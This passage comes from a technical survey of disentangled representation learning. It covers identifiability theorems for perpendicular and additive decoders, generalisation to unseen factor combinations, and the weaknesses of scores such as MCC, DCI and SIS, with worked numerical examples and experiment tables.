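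Matthes and colleagues tested the penalty on nonlinear generators by training 120 autoencoders on synthetic data. The factors had three dimensions each and a standard normal distribution, and invertible networks turned them into observations. Each factor had some outputs of its own and shared others with its neighbours in a chain. The researchers compared overlaps of 0, 5, 20 and 50%, using 2, 3 or 5 slots, two penalty strengths and five random seeds. At the 50% level, a slot with two neighbours actually shared about 66% of its outputs.

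When the overlap was small, the contrast was a reliable substitute for Type S. As the overlap grew, more runs ended in bad local minima, solutions that small adjustments can't improve even though better ones exist. These minima may not be the only cause of failure, since the fainter pixels show that even an entangled decoder can have the lowest contrast. The rule about sharing fewer than half the pixels covers only one-dimensional factors, so we can't tell from the overlap whether these generators were Type S independent.

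### Is it enough for effects to be perpendicular?

Type D makes the product of two factors' effects vanish at every pixel. The perpendicularity condition of Gresele and colleagues requires only that these products add up to zero over the whole image:

(∂g/∂sᵢ) · (∂g/∂sⱼ) = 0.

Matthes and colleagues call this Type O but give no theorem for it. They state that it can't identify even one-dimensional factors without assumptions about the factors' distribution. For instance, if g(s) = s, the axes remain perpendicular after any rotation. In the earlier five-pixel example, the rotated decoder satisfies the condition and the true one doesn't.

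Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, seem to contradict this. Their abstract announces that perpendicular effects identify the factors without statistical independence, provided that all combinations of factor values are possible. For dependent factors, the theorem assumes the following:

- The generator is invertible and analytic, which means that a power series describes it near every point.
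- The effects of different factors are perpendicular at every setting.
- The possible settings fill a bounded box, after we rescale each factor separately if necessary.
- A further condition, described below, limits how the directions of the effects in one model can turn relative to those in another.

Requiring the factors to fill a box serves much of the purpose that assuming independence usually serves. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball on a rectangular field. Its position can be described by two Cartesian coordinates or by distance and angle, and in either description, changing each coordinate separately moves the ball in perpendicular directions. Only the Cartesian coordinates fill a box, because the greatest possible distance depends on the angle. On a field shaped like a slice of a ring, distance and angle would meet the requirement instead.

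The proof compares two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same images. The map between their latents sends the faces of one box to faces of the other, which forces the two sets of directions to line up along every edge. Extending this alignment to the interior of the box requires the further condition that if the relative directions don't turn, to any order, when we vary the latents one at a time from some point, they also don't turn when we vary several together. Simon and colleagues defend this condition by arguing that an effect that appears only under joint variation would belong to no individual factor.

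Without this condition, the conclusion is false. Let two factors fill the unit square, and let a second model have latents u₁ and u₂ with

s₁ = u₁ + (0.3/π) sin(πu₁) cos(πu₂)

s₂ = u₂ − (0.3/π) cos(πu₁) sin(πu₂).

This map sends the square onto itself and each edge onto itself. Write c for 0.3 cos(πu₁) cos(πu₂) and d for 0.3 sin(πu₁) sin(πu₂). A small step in u₁ changes the factors in the proportion (1 + c, d), and a small step in u₂ changes them in the proportion (−d, 1 − c). Now choose a generator in which the effects of s₁ and s₂ are perpendicular and have squared lengths 1 − c and 1 + c. A theorem of John Nash guarantees that one exists if the images have enough pixels. The inner product of the effects of u₁ and u₂ is then

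−(1 − c)(1 + c)d + (1 + c)(1 − c)d = 0,

so they are perpendicular too.

Both models fill the square and can produce the same images with the same frequencies. Their axes point the same way along the edges, but at the centre the second model's axes are rotated by about 17 degrees, so each latent mixes the factors. The further condition excludes this pair because, near the corner where both latents are zero, the rotation is roughly proportional to u₁u₂, so it appears only when both latents vary.

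The two papers are therefore compatible. Matthes and colleagues are right that perpendicular effects don't guarantee disentanglement. Simon and colleagues don't assume independence, but they do assume that the possible settings form a box, which is still an assumption about the distribution. Their theorem also depends on a condition missing from their abstract. The counterexample needs a specially chosen generator, so it is hard to say how often real generators would violate that condition.

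Their experiments still suggest that perpendicularity helps. They trained 720 normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that turn a simple distribution into that of the data. The generators that produced the data had 3, 6 or 9 factors, whose effects were perpendicular. Flows trained with a penalty for non-perpendicular effects often recovered the factors almost perfectly, whether or not the factors were independent. Without the penalty, flows fitted the data but didn't recover the factors.

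If the factors *are* independent, less is needed, though how much less is only partly known. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) shows that a conformal decoder, which preserves all angles between small changes, determines the factors up to order, sign, shift and a common scale. This result requires three or more factors, of which at most one is Gaussian. For the larger class of decoders in which different factors have perpendicular effects, the paper proves only a local version of the result. Simon and colleagues give a theorem for independent factors in this larger class, but it again relies on their condition about joint variation.

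Sometimes other information first narrows the set of possible latents. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) starts from an encoder that recovers the factors up to a linear map, and requires its latents to have perpendicular gradients. If the squared lengths of the gradients change by different ratios between two images, only the correct latents, up to order and scale, meet this requirement at both. Suppose the gradients of two correct latents both have length 1 in the first image, and have lengths 2 and 1 in the second. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees keeps their gradients perpendicular in the first image, but gives them an inner product of −1.5 in the second.

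*Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen et al., 2026) uses data from several domains, such as handwritten digits in different colours. The digit's identity is the content, which has the same distribution in every domain, and its colour is the style, whose distribution varies. If the styles differ enough between domains, a model that matches the image distributions learns a content slot that depends only on the true content. Requiring content and style changes to move the image in perpendicular directions then separates the style from the content. Changing only the true style changes only the learned style slot, so the true and learned styles move the image in the same directions. The perpendicular directions, which belong to content, must then match too, so changing the true content can't affect the learned style.

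Rotations are not a problem here because the domains already determine which changes belong to style. Timilsina and colleagues find that if the blocks are only approximately perpendicular, the content slot is still correct but the style slot may contain traces of content.

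## Does disentanglement extend to combinations of factors absent from training?

Definition 2 requires g = ĝ∘h on the whole set S of factor settings, and Matthes and colleagues assume that every region of S has positive probability in the data. Real training sets often leave out settings we care about. Let the training region T be the set of settings that appear in the training images, and suppose a model satisfies Definition 2 on T.

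Suppose two balls move up and down in separate columns, with heights s₁ and s₂ between 0 and 1, and no training image shows both balls above 0.5. T is then L-shaped, a unit square without its upper right quarter. Since h is decomposable, it consists of two maps, h₁ and h₂. Each ball still takes every height somewhere in T, so the values of h on T determine both maps. The settings (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) give h₁(0.9) and h₂(0.9), so the only possible code for the new setting (0.9, 0.9) is (h₁(0.9), h₂(0.9)).

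The definition therefore determines which code belongs to the new setting, but not what image the decoder produces from it. If we added a patch of noise to the true generator that fades in only when both latents exceed 0.5, the resulting decoder would still satisfy the definition on T. An encoder could also satisfy it on T by returning the true heights for every training image, yet return (0, 0) for every image with both balls high. Unlike most codes outside the range of h, these new codes have a correct output, because g is defined for them.

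### Both balls high

Lachapelle and colleagues showed in 2023 that an additive decoder has no such freedom. If the generator is a sum of one term per ball, then

g(0.9, 0.9) = g(0.9, 0.1) + g(0.1, 0.9) − g(0.1, 0.1),

because the terms for the low balls cancel. All three images on the right occur in training. If the learned decoder is additive too, ĝ∘h satisfies the same equation. It agrees with g on the three training images, so it must also agree on the new one. The same calculation works for every missing pair of heights.

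Lachapelle and colleagues call the set of all combinations of the values seen in training the *Cartesian-product extension*. Their theorem says that ĝ matches the true generator on the whole extension, up to a separate re-expression of each slot. The conditions are those of their local-to-global theorem. Besides a path-connected T and additive decoders with injective terms, they include the following:

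- The generator and the learned decoder have inverses on their ranges, and these maps and their inverses are twice continuously differentiable.
- The generator is "sufficiently nonlinear", which means that the first and second derivatives of its terms are linearly independent at every training setting. With two heights, there are four such derivatives, so an image needs at least four pixels.
- T is *regularly closed*, meaning that it is the closure of its interior. This holds when the factors have a probability density and fails when they are discrete.
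- The encoder is continuous, and reconstruction is perfect on the training images.

The nonlinearity condition serves only to establish disentanglement on T. The step to new combinations relies on additivity and the shape of T.

The theorem covers new combinations but not new values, so it doesn't apply if a ball rises to 1.2. Some new combinations may also make no sense. If the balls can move anywhere in a plane and training excludes overlaps, the extension still includes settings with both balls in the same place, where an additive decoder would add their colours together. Lachapelle and colleagues must therefore also assume that all the new combinations are reasonable before they can conclude that the new images are too.

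They trained autoencoders on 64 by 64 pixel colour images of the two balls, drawn from the L-shaped training region, with ten random initialisations for each type of decoder. The matching score below is the average rank correlation, in per cent, between each height and its matching latent.

| | Additive decoder | Non-additive decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, training region | 0.06 | 0.06 |
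| Reconstruction error, both balls high | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Matching score, training region | 91.5 | 70.6 |
| Matching score, both balls high | 89.5 | 73.7 |

The standard errors of the matching scores are between 3.6 and 5.2 points. In the plotted examples, only the additive decoder could draw both balls in the upper half. The additive model's reconstruction error still nearly doubled outside the training region. This is consistent with the theorem, because reconstruction also depends on the encoder, which the theorem doesn't cover outside that region.

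### Interactions and gaps

Additivity is a strong restriction. In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady and colleagues extended the result to generators that also contain polynomial terms involving several slots, up to degree 2. For the two balls, such a generator could have the form

g(s) = g₁(s₁) + g₂(s₂) + c·s₁s₂,

where c is a fixed image. The training region is enough to determine c, since g(0.4, 0.4) − g(0.4, 0) − g(0, 0.4) + g(0, 0) equals 0.16c. We can then correct the earlier formula for g(0.9, 0.9) by adding 0.64c. More generally, a polynomial of limited degree that we know on a small interval is known everywhere, and the proof applies this to derivatives along lines that cross the training region.

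Their theorem requires a regularly closed training region but, as stated, not a connected one. It needs both. Consider again the two groups of squares, in which size and colour are either both between 0 and 1 or both between 2 and 3. Let the observation be (s₁, s₂, 0), and let the decoder be

ĝ(z) = (z₁, z₂, ρ(z₁) − ρ(z₂)),

where ρ is a smooth function that equals 0 up to 1 and equals 1 from 2 onwards. This decoder is additive and smoothly invertible on its range, and it is exactly right for both groups, because the two ρ terms cancel. For a small bluish square with factors (0.5, 2.5), however, its third output is −1 instead of 0. Training on two separate groups leaves an additive decoder free to add an arbitrary constant image when it combines a size from one group with a colour from the other.

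### Does the encoder fail or the decoder?

Before these theorems were proved, experiments had shown that models with high disentanglement scores could fail on new combinations of factors. Montero, Bowers and colleagues asked in *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) whether the encoder or the decoder was responsible. The encoder might assign the wrong code to a new image, or the decoder might generate the wrong image from the right code.

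They trained models to replace one factor of an image with the corresponding factor of a second image, which produced codes with alignment scores typically above 0.95. For the data set of hearts, ovals and squares, they left out of training all images with a square in the right half of the frame, but kept squares on the left and other shapes on the right. Given a square on the right, the models typically drew a different shape, such as an oval, in the correct place. The encoder also made errors, placing the new images close to codes it had learned for familiar combinations. Two data sets of three-dimensional objects gave similar results, though the codes shifted less in one of them.

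Montero and colleagues ran two further tests to isolate the encoder. In the first, they trained the encoder alone to output the true factor values, and it failed on the same combinations. In the second, they trained a whole model on all combinations, froze its decoder, and retrained the encoder with some combinations missing. The decoder had already learned to generate every combination, so the remaining errors had to come from the encoder. These tests show that encoders fail, but not that a decoder trained on the restricted data would have succeeded.

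The models did succeed when the missing combination involved factors that affect different pixels, such as the colours of a floor and a wall. But shape and position jointly determine the same pixels, and Montero and colleagues concluded that a model must learn how such factors interact. The additive theorem doesn't apply to shape and position, because moving a square changes different pixels from moving an oval, so the image is not a sum of a shape term and a position term.

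Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, found errors in both the decoder and the encoder. They used Slot Attention, a widely used model that divides an image among slots, on scenes with two non-overlapping objects. Its standard decoder is not additive and failed on new combinations. An additive replacement drew these combinations correctly when given the right codes, but the encoder still didn't produce those codes.

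Their remedy is a *consistency loss*. They swap slots between the codes of two training images, decode the result, and train the encoder to recover the mixed code from the new image. They prove that the whole autoencoder generalises if both losses reach zero, each pixel depends on only one object at a time, the objects are irreducible, and the training region is convex and contains every value of each slot.

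The next table gives their results for new combinations, with 1 as a perfect score. Every version scored 0.99 on familiar ones.

| Slot Attention with | Predicting the factors | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| no changes | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| an additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| the consistency loss as well | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| fixed instead of random initial slots as well | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Correcting the decoder alone made almost no difference to the complete model, which is consistent with Montero and colleagues' conclusion about the encoder. Researchers still disagree about whether disentanglement is associated with success on new combinations. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) cites studies on both sides, and *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) calls the relationship unclear and treats interacting factors as the hard case.

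### Why an encoder is harder to constrain

*Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is much harder to build an encoder that extends correctly to new combinations than an additive decoder that does so. The paper compares *generative* methods, which invert a learned decoder to obtain a code, with *non-generative* ones, which train an encoder to produce it directly. It assumes that the true generator is invertible and has the form from *Interaction Asymmetry*, a sum of separate terms plus a limited polynomial. Both methods then generalise if they match the true factors on T and keep the right form elsewhere. The decoder must have the same form as the generator, and the encoder must have the form of an inverse of such a generator.

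For an additive decoder, the constraint is again that the mixed second derivatives are zero. We can also impose this constraint at new combinations, because we can build their codes from slots seen in training.

To find the corresponding constraint on an encoder, suppose f̂(g(s)) = s. As before, a₁ and a₂ are the effects of the two factors on the pixels. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of one encoder output with respect to the pixels. Differentiating f̂(g(s)) = s by s₁ and then by s₂ gives zero on the right. On the left it gives a₁ᵀHa₂ plus a term containing ∂²g/∂s₁∂s₂, which vanishes for an additive generator. So the encoder must satisfy

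a₁ᵀHa₂ = 0.

This depends on a₁ and a₂, the directions in which real images change. If there are as many pixels as factors, we can compute these directions by inverting the encoder's Jacobian. With more pixels, many different changes to an image produce the same change in the code, and we need the set of real images to know which changes are possible. We have no images for the missing combinations, so we don't know where to impose the constraint.

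Brady and colleagues also prove that the constraint on the encoder's derivatives disappears if we don't know those directions. When the number of pixel values is at least the cube of the number of factors, almost any first derivatives and any second derivatives at a given image belong to the inverse of some generator of the assumed form. A 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 pixel values, which is enough for 23 factors.

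It is hard to ensure correct behaviour on new combinations of factors through the choice of encoder architecture. The additive generators (s₁ + s₂², s₂) and (−s₁ − s₂², −s₂) have the inverses (x₁ − x₂², x₂) and (−x₁ − x₂², −x₂). The sum of these two encoders is (−2x₂², 0), which isn't the inverse of any function. Brady and colleagues use sums like this to show that, with as many pixels as factors, any class of encoders that contains all the required inverses and is closed under addition can approximate every continuous function. Such a class doesn't favour encoders that behave correctly on new images. Networks of a fixed finite size aren't closed under addition, so the theorem doesn't exclude every architecture. Brady and colleagues say only that a suitable class seems unlikely.

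The comparison also assumes that the generator is the simple map. If the inverse were simple instead, the encoder might be easier to constrain than the decoder. Brady and colleagues acknowledge that encoders may do well under other assumptions. They defend their own as covering the largest class of generators known to determine the new images, and they link it to the idea in causality research that going from causes to effects is usually simpler than the reverse.

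### Animals on new backgrounds

To test this, Brady and colleagues used photorealistic synthetic images of animals from 32 categories against 10 backgrounds. They withheld from training combinations of animal and background, of animal and texture, or of two animals. Each encoder had three slots, and a prediction counted as correct only if all three labels were right. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the withheld combinations for encoders trained from scratch.

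| New combination | Training images | Test images | Supervised, Slot Attention | Supervised, Transformer | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal and background | 11,520 | 32,000 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 7.9 |
| animal and texture | 27,520 | 16,000 | 53.2 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| two animals | 21,760 | 21,760 | 98.0 | 95.9 | 99.9 |

All of them scored at least 99.8% on familiar combinations. On new backgrounds, the supervised encoders got fewer than three images in 32,000 right on average. The scoring is so strict that one systematic error about the background brings the total close to zero. The success with two animals fits the results of Montero and colleagues, because the animals never overlap and so affect different pixels.

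The autoencoder in the table uses only its encoder on new images. Brady and colleagues then tried two ways to make better use of its decoder. *Search* starts from the encoder's code for a new image and adjusts the code by gradient descent until the decoder reproduces the image. *Replay* decodes new combinations of familiar slots and trains the encoder on the results, as the consistency loss of Wiedemer and colleagues does.

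Replay raised accuracy on new backgrounds from 7.9% to 83.4%, and search improved it further. Replay couldn't produce new textures, because a single slot holds both the animal and its texture, but search helped with new textures too.

The decoder in these tests only approximates the form that the theory requires, through a penalty that discourages each pixel from drawing on several slots. A more flexible decoder without this penalty still reached 78.5% with replay, so the penalty accounts for only a small part of the gain. Some structure seems to matter, since a convolutional decoder without slots gained much less from search, but that decoder differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the slots. The theorems for regularly closed regions also don't cover discrete categories, such as the animals and backgrounds used here.

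The paper lists further limits. Strong occlusion makes the generator non-invertible, and complex shadows or reflections may not fit the polynomial form. Real photographs don't come with a complete list of their factors, so nobody can divide them cleanly into familiar and new combinations. The decoder also adds a lot of computing time. A training step took about 55 milliseconds for a supervised encoder and 366 for the autoencoder. Search took about 215 milliseconds per step and 750 steps per batch of 32 images, or roughly five seconds per image.

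### What more data can do for an encoder

After replay, the encoder processes new images without the decoder. So the encoder was always able to represent the right solution, but it lacked training images that showed the new combinations. A decoder can supply such images, but a larger data set could too.

Brady and colleagues tested this using encoders that other groups had pretrained on large image collections. On new backgrounds, encoders pretrained on ImageNet, a relatively small collection, did better than those trained from scratch, and encoders with larger-scale pretraining, such as DINOv2 and SigLIP2, did better still. With large-scale pretraining, encoder-only methods performed strongly on both backgrounds and textures, although the trend was weaker for textures. Brady and colleagues conclude that scale can make up for missing constraints but uses data less efficiently. The pretrained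 encoders also differ in architecture and training objective, so scale alone may not explain the improvement. The larger collections may also contain some of the withheld combinations, which would then not be new to the encoder.

More images of the same few combinations may not help much. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) reports controlled experiments in which the diversity of the training data mattered more than the amount. As training covered more combinations, encoders developed codes that were sums of vectors, one for each concept. Uselis and colleagues prove that such codes allow perfect generalisation from few combinations. The reason is similar to the one for additive decoders. The code for a penguin in a desert equals the code for a penguin in snow, plus that for a camel in a desert, minus that for a camel in snow. An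 additive decoder has this property by construction, whereas an encoder has to learn it and maintain it on new images. In their tests, the pretrained models DINO and CLIP performed above chance but imperfectly on new combinations, which suggests that they have this structure only in part.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that perfect performance on new combinations requires additive codes of this kind. It cites a 2024 study by Abbasi and colleagues in which CLIP models with more disentangled codes were more accurate on unfamiliar pairs of attributes and objects. But additive codes need not be disentangled in the sense of f̂∘g = h. For example, the code (s₁ + s₂, s₁ − s₂) is a sum of one vector for each factor, yet each of its coordinates depends on both factors.

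## How can a trained model be tested against the definition?

If we know the true factors of the images, we can test the encoder condition by changing one factor at a time and checking that only one slot changes. To test the decoder condition g = ĝ∘h, we also have to find h. If we can generate an image for any setting of the factors, we could freeze the decoder, give each factor a small network that computes one slot, and train these networks to make ĝ(h(s)) match g(s), trying different assignments of factors to slots. A small remaining error would show that the decoder nearly satisfies the definition, but a large error would be less conclusive because the search might have missed a good h.

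Common scores compare the true factors with the encoder's output. They don't test the decoder, because measuring the factors in decoded images would usually require a second network, whose errors would be counted as the decoder's.

Encoder tests can give a correct decoder a low score when g is not injective. Suppose the square has size zero in a tenth of the images, and its colour is independent of its size. In those images no encoder can do better than guess the average colour, so a prediction of colour from the code can explain at most 90% of the variance, even if the decoder is the true generator. With two identical balls listed in random order, the best prediction of the first ball's horizontal position is the average of the two balls' horizontal positions. If those positions are uncorrelated, this explains only half of the variance. SIS\*, the score from the two-ball experiment, avoids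 this ordering problem by reordering the true factors.

### Four common scores

The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) pairs latents with factors.

1. Compute the correlation between every latent and every factor, and ignore the signs.
2. Find the one-to-one pairing with the largest total correlation.
3. Average the correlations in that pairing.

With as many latents as factors, an MCC of 1 implies the whole encoder condition, because each latent must then be a linear function of its own factor. Rank correlation allows any increasing or decreasing function. A score below 1 is harder to interpret because either mixing or a curved relationship could cause it. Latents outside the pairing don't affect the score.

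*DCI* stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. These roughly match the three requirements on a code: each latent encodes only one factor, each factor is encoded in only one latent, and the code keeps all the information about the factors.

1. Train a predictor for each factor, using the whole code as input.
2. Record how important each latent is to each predictor.
3. For each latent, convert its importances into shares that add up to 1. Its disentanglement is 1 − H/log K, where H is the entropy of the shares and K the number of factors. This is 1 if the latent matters for one factor only, and 0 if it matters equally for all.
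4. Average over the latents, giving more weight to those with more total importance. The result is DCI-D.

Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor's importances across the latents. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictors.

*R²* is the share of a factor's variance that a prediction from the whole code explains, averaged over the factors. It tests only whether the code has lost information about the factors, so the 45-degree rotation, which loses none, scores a perfect 1.

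Brady and colleagues introduced the *slot identifiability score* (SIS) in 2023 for slots that hold several numbers.

1. For every slot and every true factor, train a nonlinear model to predict the factor from that slot alone, and compute its R².
2. Pair slots with factors so that the total R² is as large as possible.
3. From each slot's R² for its own factor, subtract its highest R² for any other factor.
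4. Average over the slots.

The first R² tests whether a factor's own slot determines it, and the subtraction tests whether the slot also contains information about other factors.

SIS can still penalise a good decoder. Brady and colleagues trained three kinds of model on scenes of two to four objects. Five factors described each object, but each learned slot held 16 numbers. The subtracted term was above zero for all three kinds, which suggests that slots contained information about more than one object. The researchers presume that the decoders ignored the extra information. If so, this is the kind of penalty Leeb and colleagues warned about.

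### An example by hand

Let size s₁ and colour s₂ be jointly Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let the encoder produce the mixed code

z = (s₁ + 0.5s₂, 0.5s₁ + s₂).

This is a two-factor version of an example that Joshi and colleagues use to analyse MCC. With ρ = 0.9, the covariance of s₁ and z₁ is 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45. The variance of z₁ is 1 + 0.25 + 0.9 = 2.15, so the correlation is 1.45/√2.15 = 0.99. By symmetry, s₂ and z₂ have the same correlation. The other pairing gives 0.95, so the MCC is 0.99, even though each latent mixes both factors. With independent factors, the same encoder scores 0.89.

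The table adds the other scores and compares this code with the disentangled code (s₁, s₂). DCI-D here uses linear predictors and measures importance by the size of their coefficients.

| Code | ρ | MCC | DCI-D | R² | SIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| disentangled | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| disentangled | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.19 |
| mixed | 0 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.60 |
| mixed | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.07 |

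SIS drops to 0.19 for the disentangled code because size alone predicts 81% of the variance in colour, so a slot that contains only size seems to contain colour too. Correlation can also make SIS give the same score to a disentangled code and one that mixes the factors. With ρ = 0.6, the disentangled code (s₁, s₂) scores 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 in each slot. The code (s₁, (s₂ − 0.6s₁)/0.8) has the same scores, even though its second latent mixes the factors, because that latent has an R² of 0.64 for colour and 0 for size.

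This matters for the theory of Matthes and colleagues, which allows strongly dependent factors. If we have the program that generates the images, we can avoid the problem by testing on a separate set of images whose factors are sampled independently. But the encoder may then fail on some images only because it saw few like them in training.

### Which scores fail, and when

Joshi and colleagues examined such failures systematically. They trained no encoders and built the codes directly from the factors, so any error had to come from the score. They used four kinds of data:

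- independent factors
- correlated factors
- data in which one factor determines another, as temperature determines resistance in their circuit
- data in which several factors jointly determine another, as current and resistance determine voltage.

Their codes range from reordered and rescaled factors to pure noise. Some mix the factors or leave some out, while others use more latents than factors. They used five factors and 1,000 samples except when varying those numbers. The table gives some of the worst results.

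| Code | Misleading score |
|---|---|
| every latent mixes strongly correlated factors | MCC up to 0.97 |
| one factor of ten kept, the rest discarded | MCC of 1 |
| each factor spread over several latents, none of which determines it alone | MCC falls from about 0.85 with two latents per factor to 0.65 with ten |
| more latents than factors, all of them mixtures | DCI-D rises from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per factor to 0.80 with ten |
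| random noise, with half as many latents as samples | MCC of 0.83 |

*Correlated factors.* DCI-D was near zero for almost any linear mixture. Joshi and colleagues count this as a false negative because the code still contains all the information. A low score is correct under the definition with a decomposable map, but a useful mixture then scores much like noise. Their checklist recommends R² for correlated factors, but R² cannot detect mixing, so it tests neither the encoder definition nor the decoder definition.

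When the factors are independent, R² falls roughly in proportion to the number of factors discarded, as it should. The results for DCI-D are inconsistent. The paper proves that the score approaches 1 with enough samples however many factors are missing, and its overview reports a perfect score with nine of ten missing. But in the experiment, the score declined steadily as factors were removed. The way the importances are scaled may explain this. If a discarded factor gets importances near zero, it drops out of the average. Many programs instead rescale the importances to add up to 1 for every factor, however poor the prediction. If the code has a single latent, that latent then seems equally important for all ten factors, and DCI-D is 0.

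A code can omit a factor without losing information if the other factors determine it. R² and DCI-D correctly stayed near 1 when the missing factor was the cube of one that remained. When the missing factor depended jointly on two others, no score reflected that the code was still complete.

*More latents than factors.* Every score stayed stable only when the extra latents were plain copies of the factors. The distributed code in the table can consist of the sine and cosine of each factor. MCC undervalues this code because it allows only one latent per factor, while DCI-D stays near 1. DCI-D overvalues mixtures, since its score rises with the number of latents although the code is no less mixed. R² collapsed when latents such as s₁s₂ were added to a code with one nonlinear latent per factor, although the paper's overview describes R² as robust to extra latents.

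With m latents and n samples of pure noise, chance correlations are typically about 1/√n, and the MCC uses the largest. Its expected value is therefore at least about √(2 log m / n), which is 0.48 for 10 latents and 20 samples. Joshi and colleagues call MCC unreliable whenever m/n exceeds 0.1, but this rule doesn't follow from their formula. For 4,096 latents and 8,192 samples, m/n is also 0.5, yet the formula gives only 0.05. They also advise computing every score for a random code of the same size and reporting it next to the real one, which is safer than relying on the m/n rule.

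MCC is nevertheless the most common choice. Joshi and colleagues found that of 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA from 2020 to 2025, 25 used MCC, 9 used R² and 2 used DCI.

### Turning a definition into a score

Zhang and Sugiyama derive a score from the definition by replacing each of its logical parts with an operation on non-negative numbers, where zero stands for "true".

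| In the definition | In the score |
|---|---|
| two things are equal | the distance between them |
| A and B | the sum of their scores |
| A or B | the smaller score |
| for all | a maximum, sum or mean |
| there exists | the smallest achievable value (infimum) |
| A implies B | B's score minus A's, or zero if that is negative |

The score for modularity, for example, is the distance from f̂∘g to the nearest map that applies a separate function to each factor.

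Their earlier example had two factors, each 0 or 1, and mapped the settings (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) to the codes (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and (7, 8). The first latent should depend only on the first factor, but it is 1 or 3 when that factor is 0, and 5 or 7 when it is 1. The best single value for each case is the mean, 2 for the first and 6 for the second, which gives a mean squared error of 1. For the second latent, the best values are 4 and 6, with a mean squared error of 4. The score is 1 + 4 = 5, and the nearest modular code is (2, 4), (2, 6), (6, 4) and (6, 6).

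Zhang and Sugiyama prove that a score of zero guarantees the property. If the definition contains "there exists", some candidate must also achieve the smallest value, since otherwise a score of zero means only that candidates come arbitrarily close. The converse holds if the definition contains no "implies", but can fail otherwise. For example, "equal codes imply equal factors" becomes a measure of how much the encoder shrinks distances, so an encoder that multiplies its input by 0.01 gets a non-zero score even though it is injective.

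The test scores were rescaled so that 1 was perfect. The code that copies every factor into every slot scored 1 on both DCI-D and FactorVAE, although it isn't modular. The new modularity scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.67. This wide range shows a limitation of the method, which defines what a perfect score means but not how to grade an imperfect one. Random codes scored 0.78 when the calculation used variances and 0.05 when it used the largest difference. Units also matter, because dividing all the latents by 100 divides a variance by 10,000 and makes any code look nearly modular.

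Zhang and Sugiyama apply their method to properties of encoders, but it works for Definition 2 too. "There is a decomposable h such that g(s) = ĝ(h(s)) for all s" becomes

inf_h E‖g(s) − ĝ(h(s))‖²,

where h ranges over decomposable maps and E averages over settings. This is the error that the search for h at the start of this section tries to minimise.

We can calculate the score for the five-pixel example with independent standard Gaussian factors and the decoder rotated by 45 degrees. The first factor moves the image along a₁ = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), but its slot can only move the image along c₁ = (0.71, 0.71, 1.41, 0.71, 0.71). The best h₁ reproduces the part of a₁ that lies along c₁, which leaves an error of 3 − (a₁·c₁)²/4 = 1. The same calculation for the second factor leaves 2, so the score is 3, half of the images' total variance of 6. For a rotation of 1 degree, the score is about 0.0016.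 Definition 2 rejects both decoders, but the score shows that the one rotated by 1 degree is almost right. Rescaling the latents doesn't change the score, because we measure the error in the images.

### Recovery up to a tolerance

Trained models never match a definition exactly, so Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, build a tolerance ε into theirs. They distinguish two kinds of recovery. A model is *statistically* ε-nearly identifiable if any two encoders f and f′ that minimise its training loss satisfy

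‖f − t∘f′‖ ≤ ε

for some t from a chosen class, such as rotations or reorderings with changes of sign. The norm is the largest difference over the data, ignoring sets of probability zero. It is *structurally* ε-nearly identifiable if every such encoder satisfies ‖t∘f − u‖ ≤ ε, where u(x) stands for the true factors of image x.

If t can only reorder latents and change signs, the structural version is an approximate form of the encoder condition. It is stricter in that it doesn't allow each factor to be transformed by its own function. It also requires u(x) to be well defined, which excludes the two identical balls unless we fix their order. Because ε measures error in the code, a model can have a small ε while its decoder produces visibly wrong images, or a large ε while the images look right.

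Nelson and colleagues' main theorem covers models whose training determines their outputs, such as autoencoders with perfect reconstruction. If the decoder locally stretches or shrinks distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, any two trained encoders agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, within a tolerance proportional to √(2L + L²). The square root grows quickly for small L, reaching 0.14 at L = 0.01 and 0.46 at L = 0.1. ICA can then remove most of the remaining rotation if it converges well. To conclude that the result matches the true factors, they also assume that those factors are independent and non-Gaussian, the generator itself nearly preserves distances, and reconstruction is perfect.

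On four image data sets, applying ICA to the code of an ordinary autoencoder raised the average modularity score from 0.39 to 0.65. A β-VAE, which is designed for disentanglement, scored 0.59.

We can test statistical identifiability without knowing the factors, by training a model twice and comparing the codes. Nelson and colleagues did this for two runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model. After the best reordering of latents, the average difference between the codes was 0.219 of the latent space's diameter. The best rotation reduced it to 0.150 and the best linear map to 0.131. But agreement between runs doesn't show that either is disentangled, since training could lead to the same mixture of factors every time.

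### Features of networks that are already trained

Researchers often want to know whether a *feature*, a number computed from a trained network's internal activations, stands for a single concept. They commonly use a *sparse autoencoder*, which encodes the activations as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once, and decodes the features back into activations. Nobody has a list of true factors for ordinary text or photographs, so tests rely on concepts that the researchers choose.

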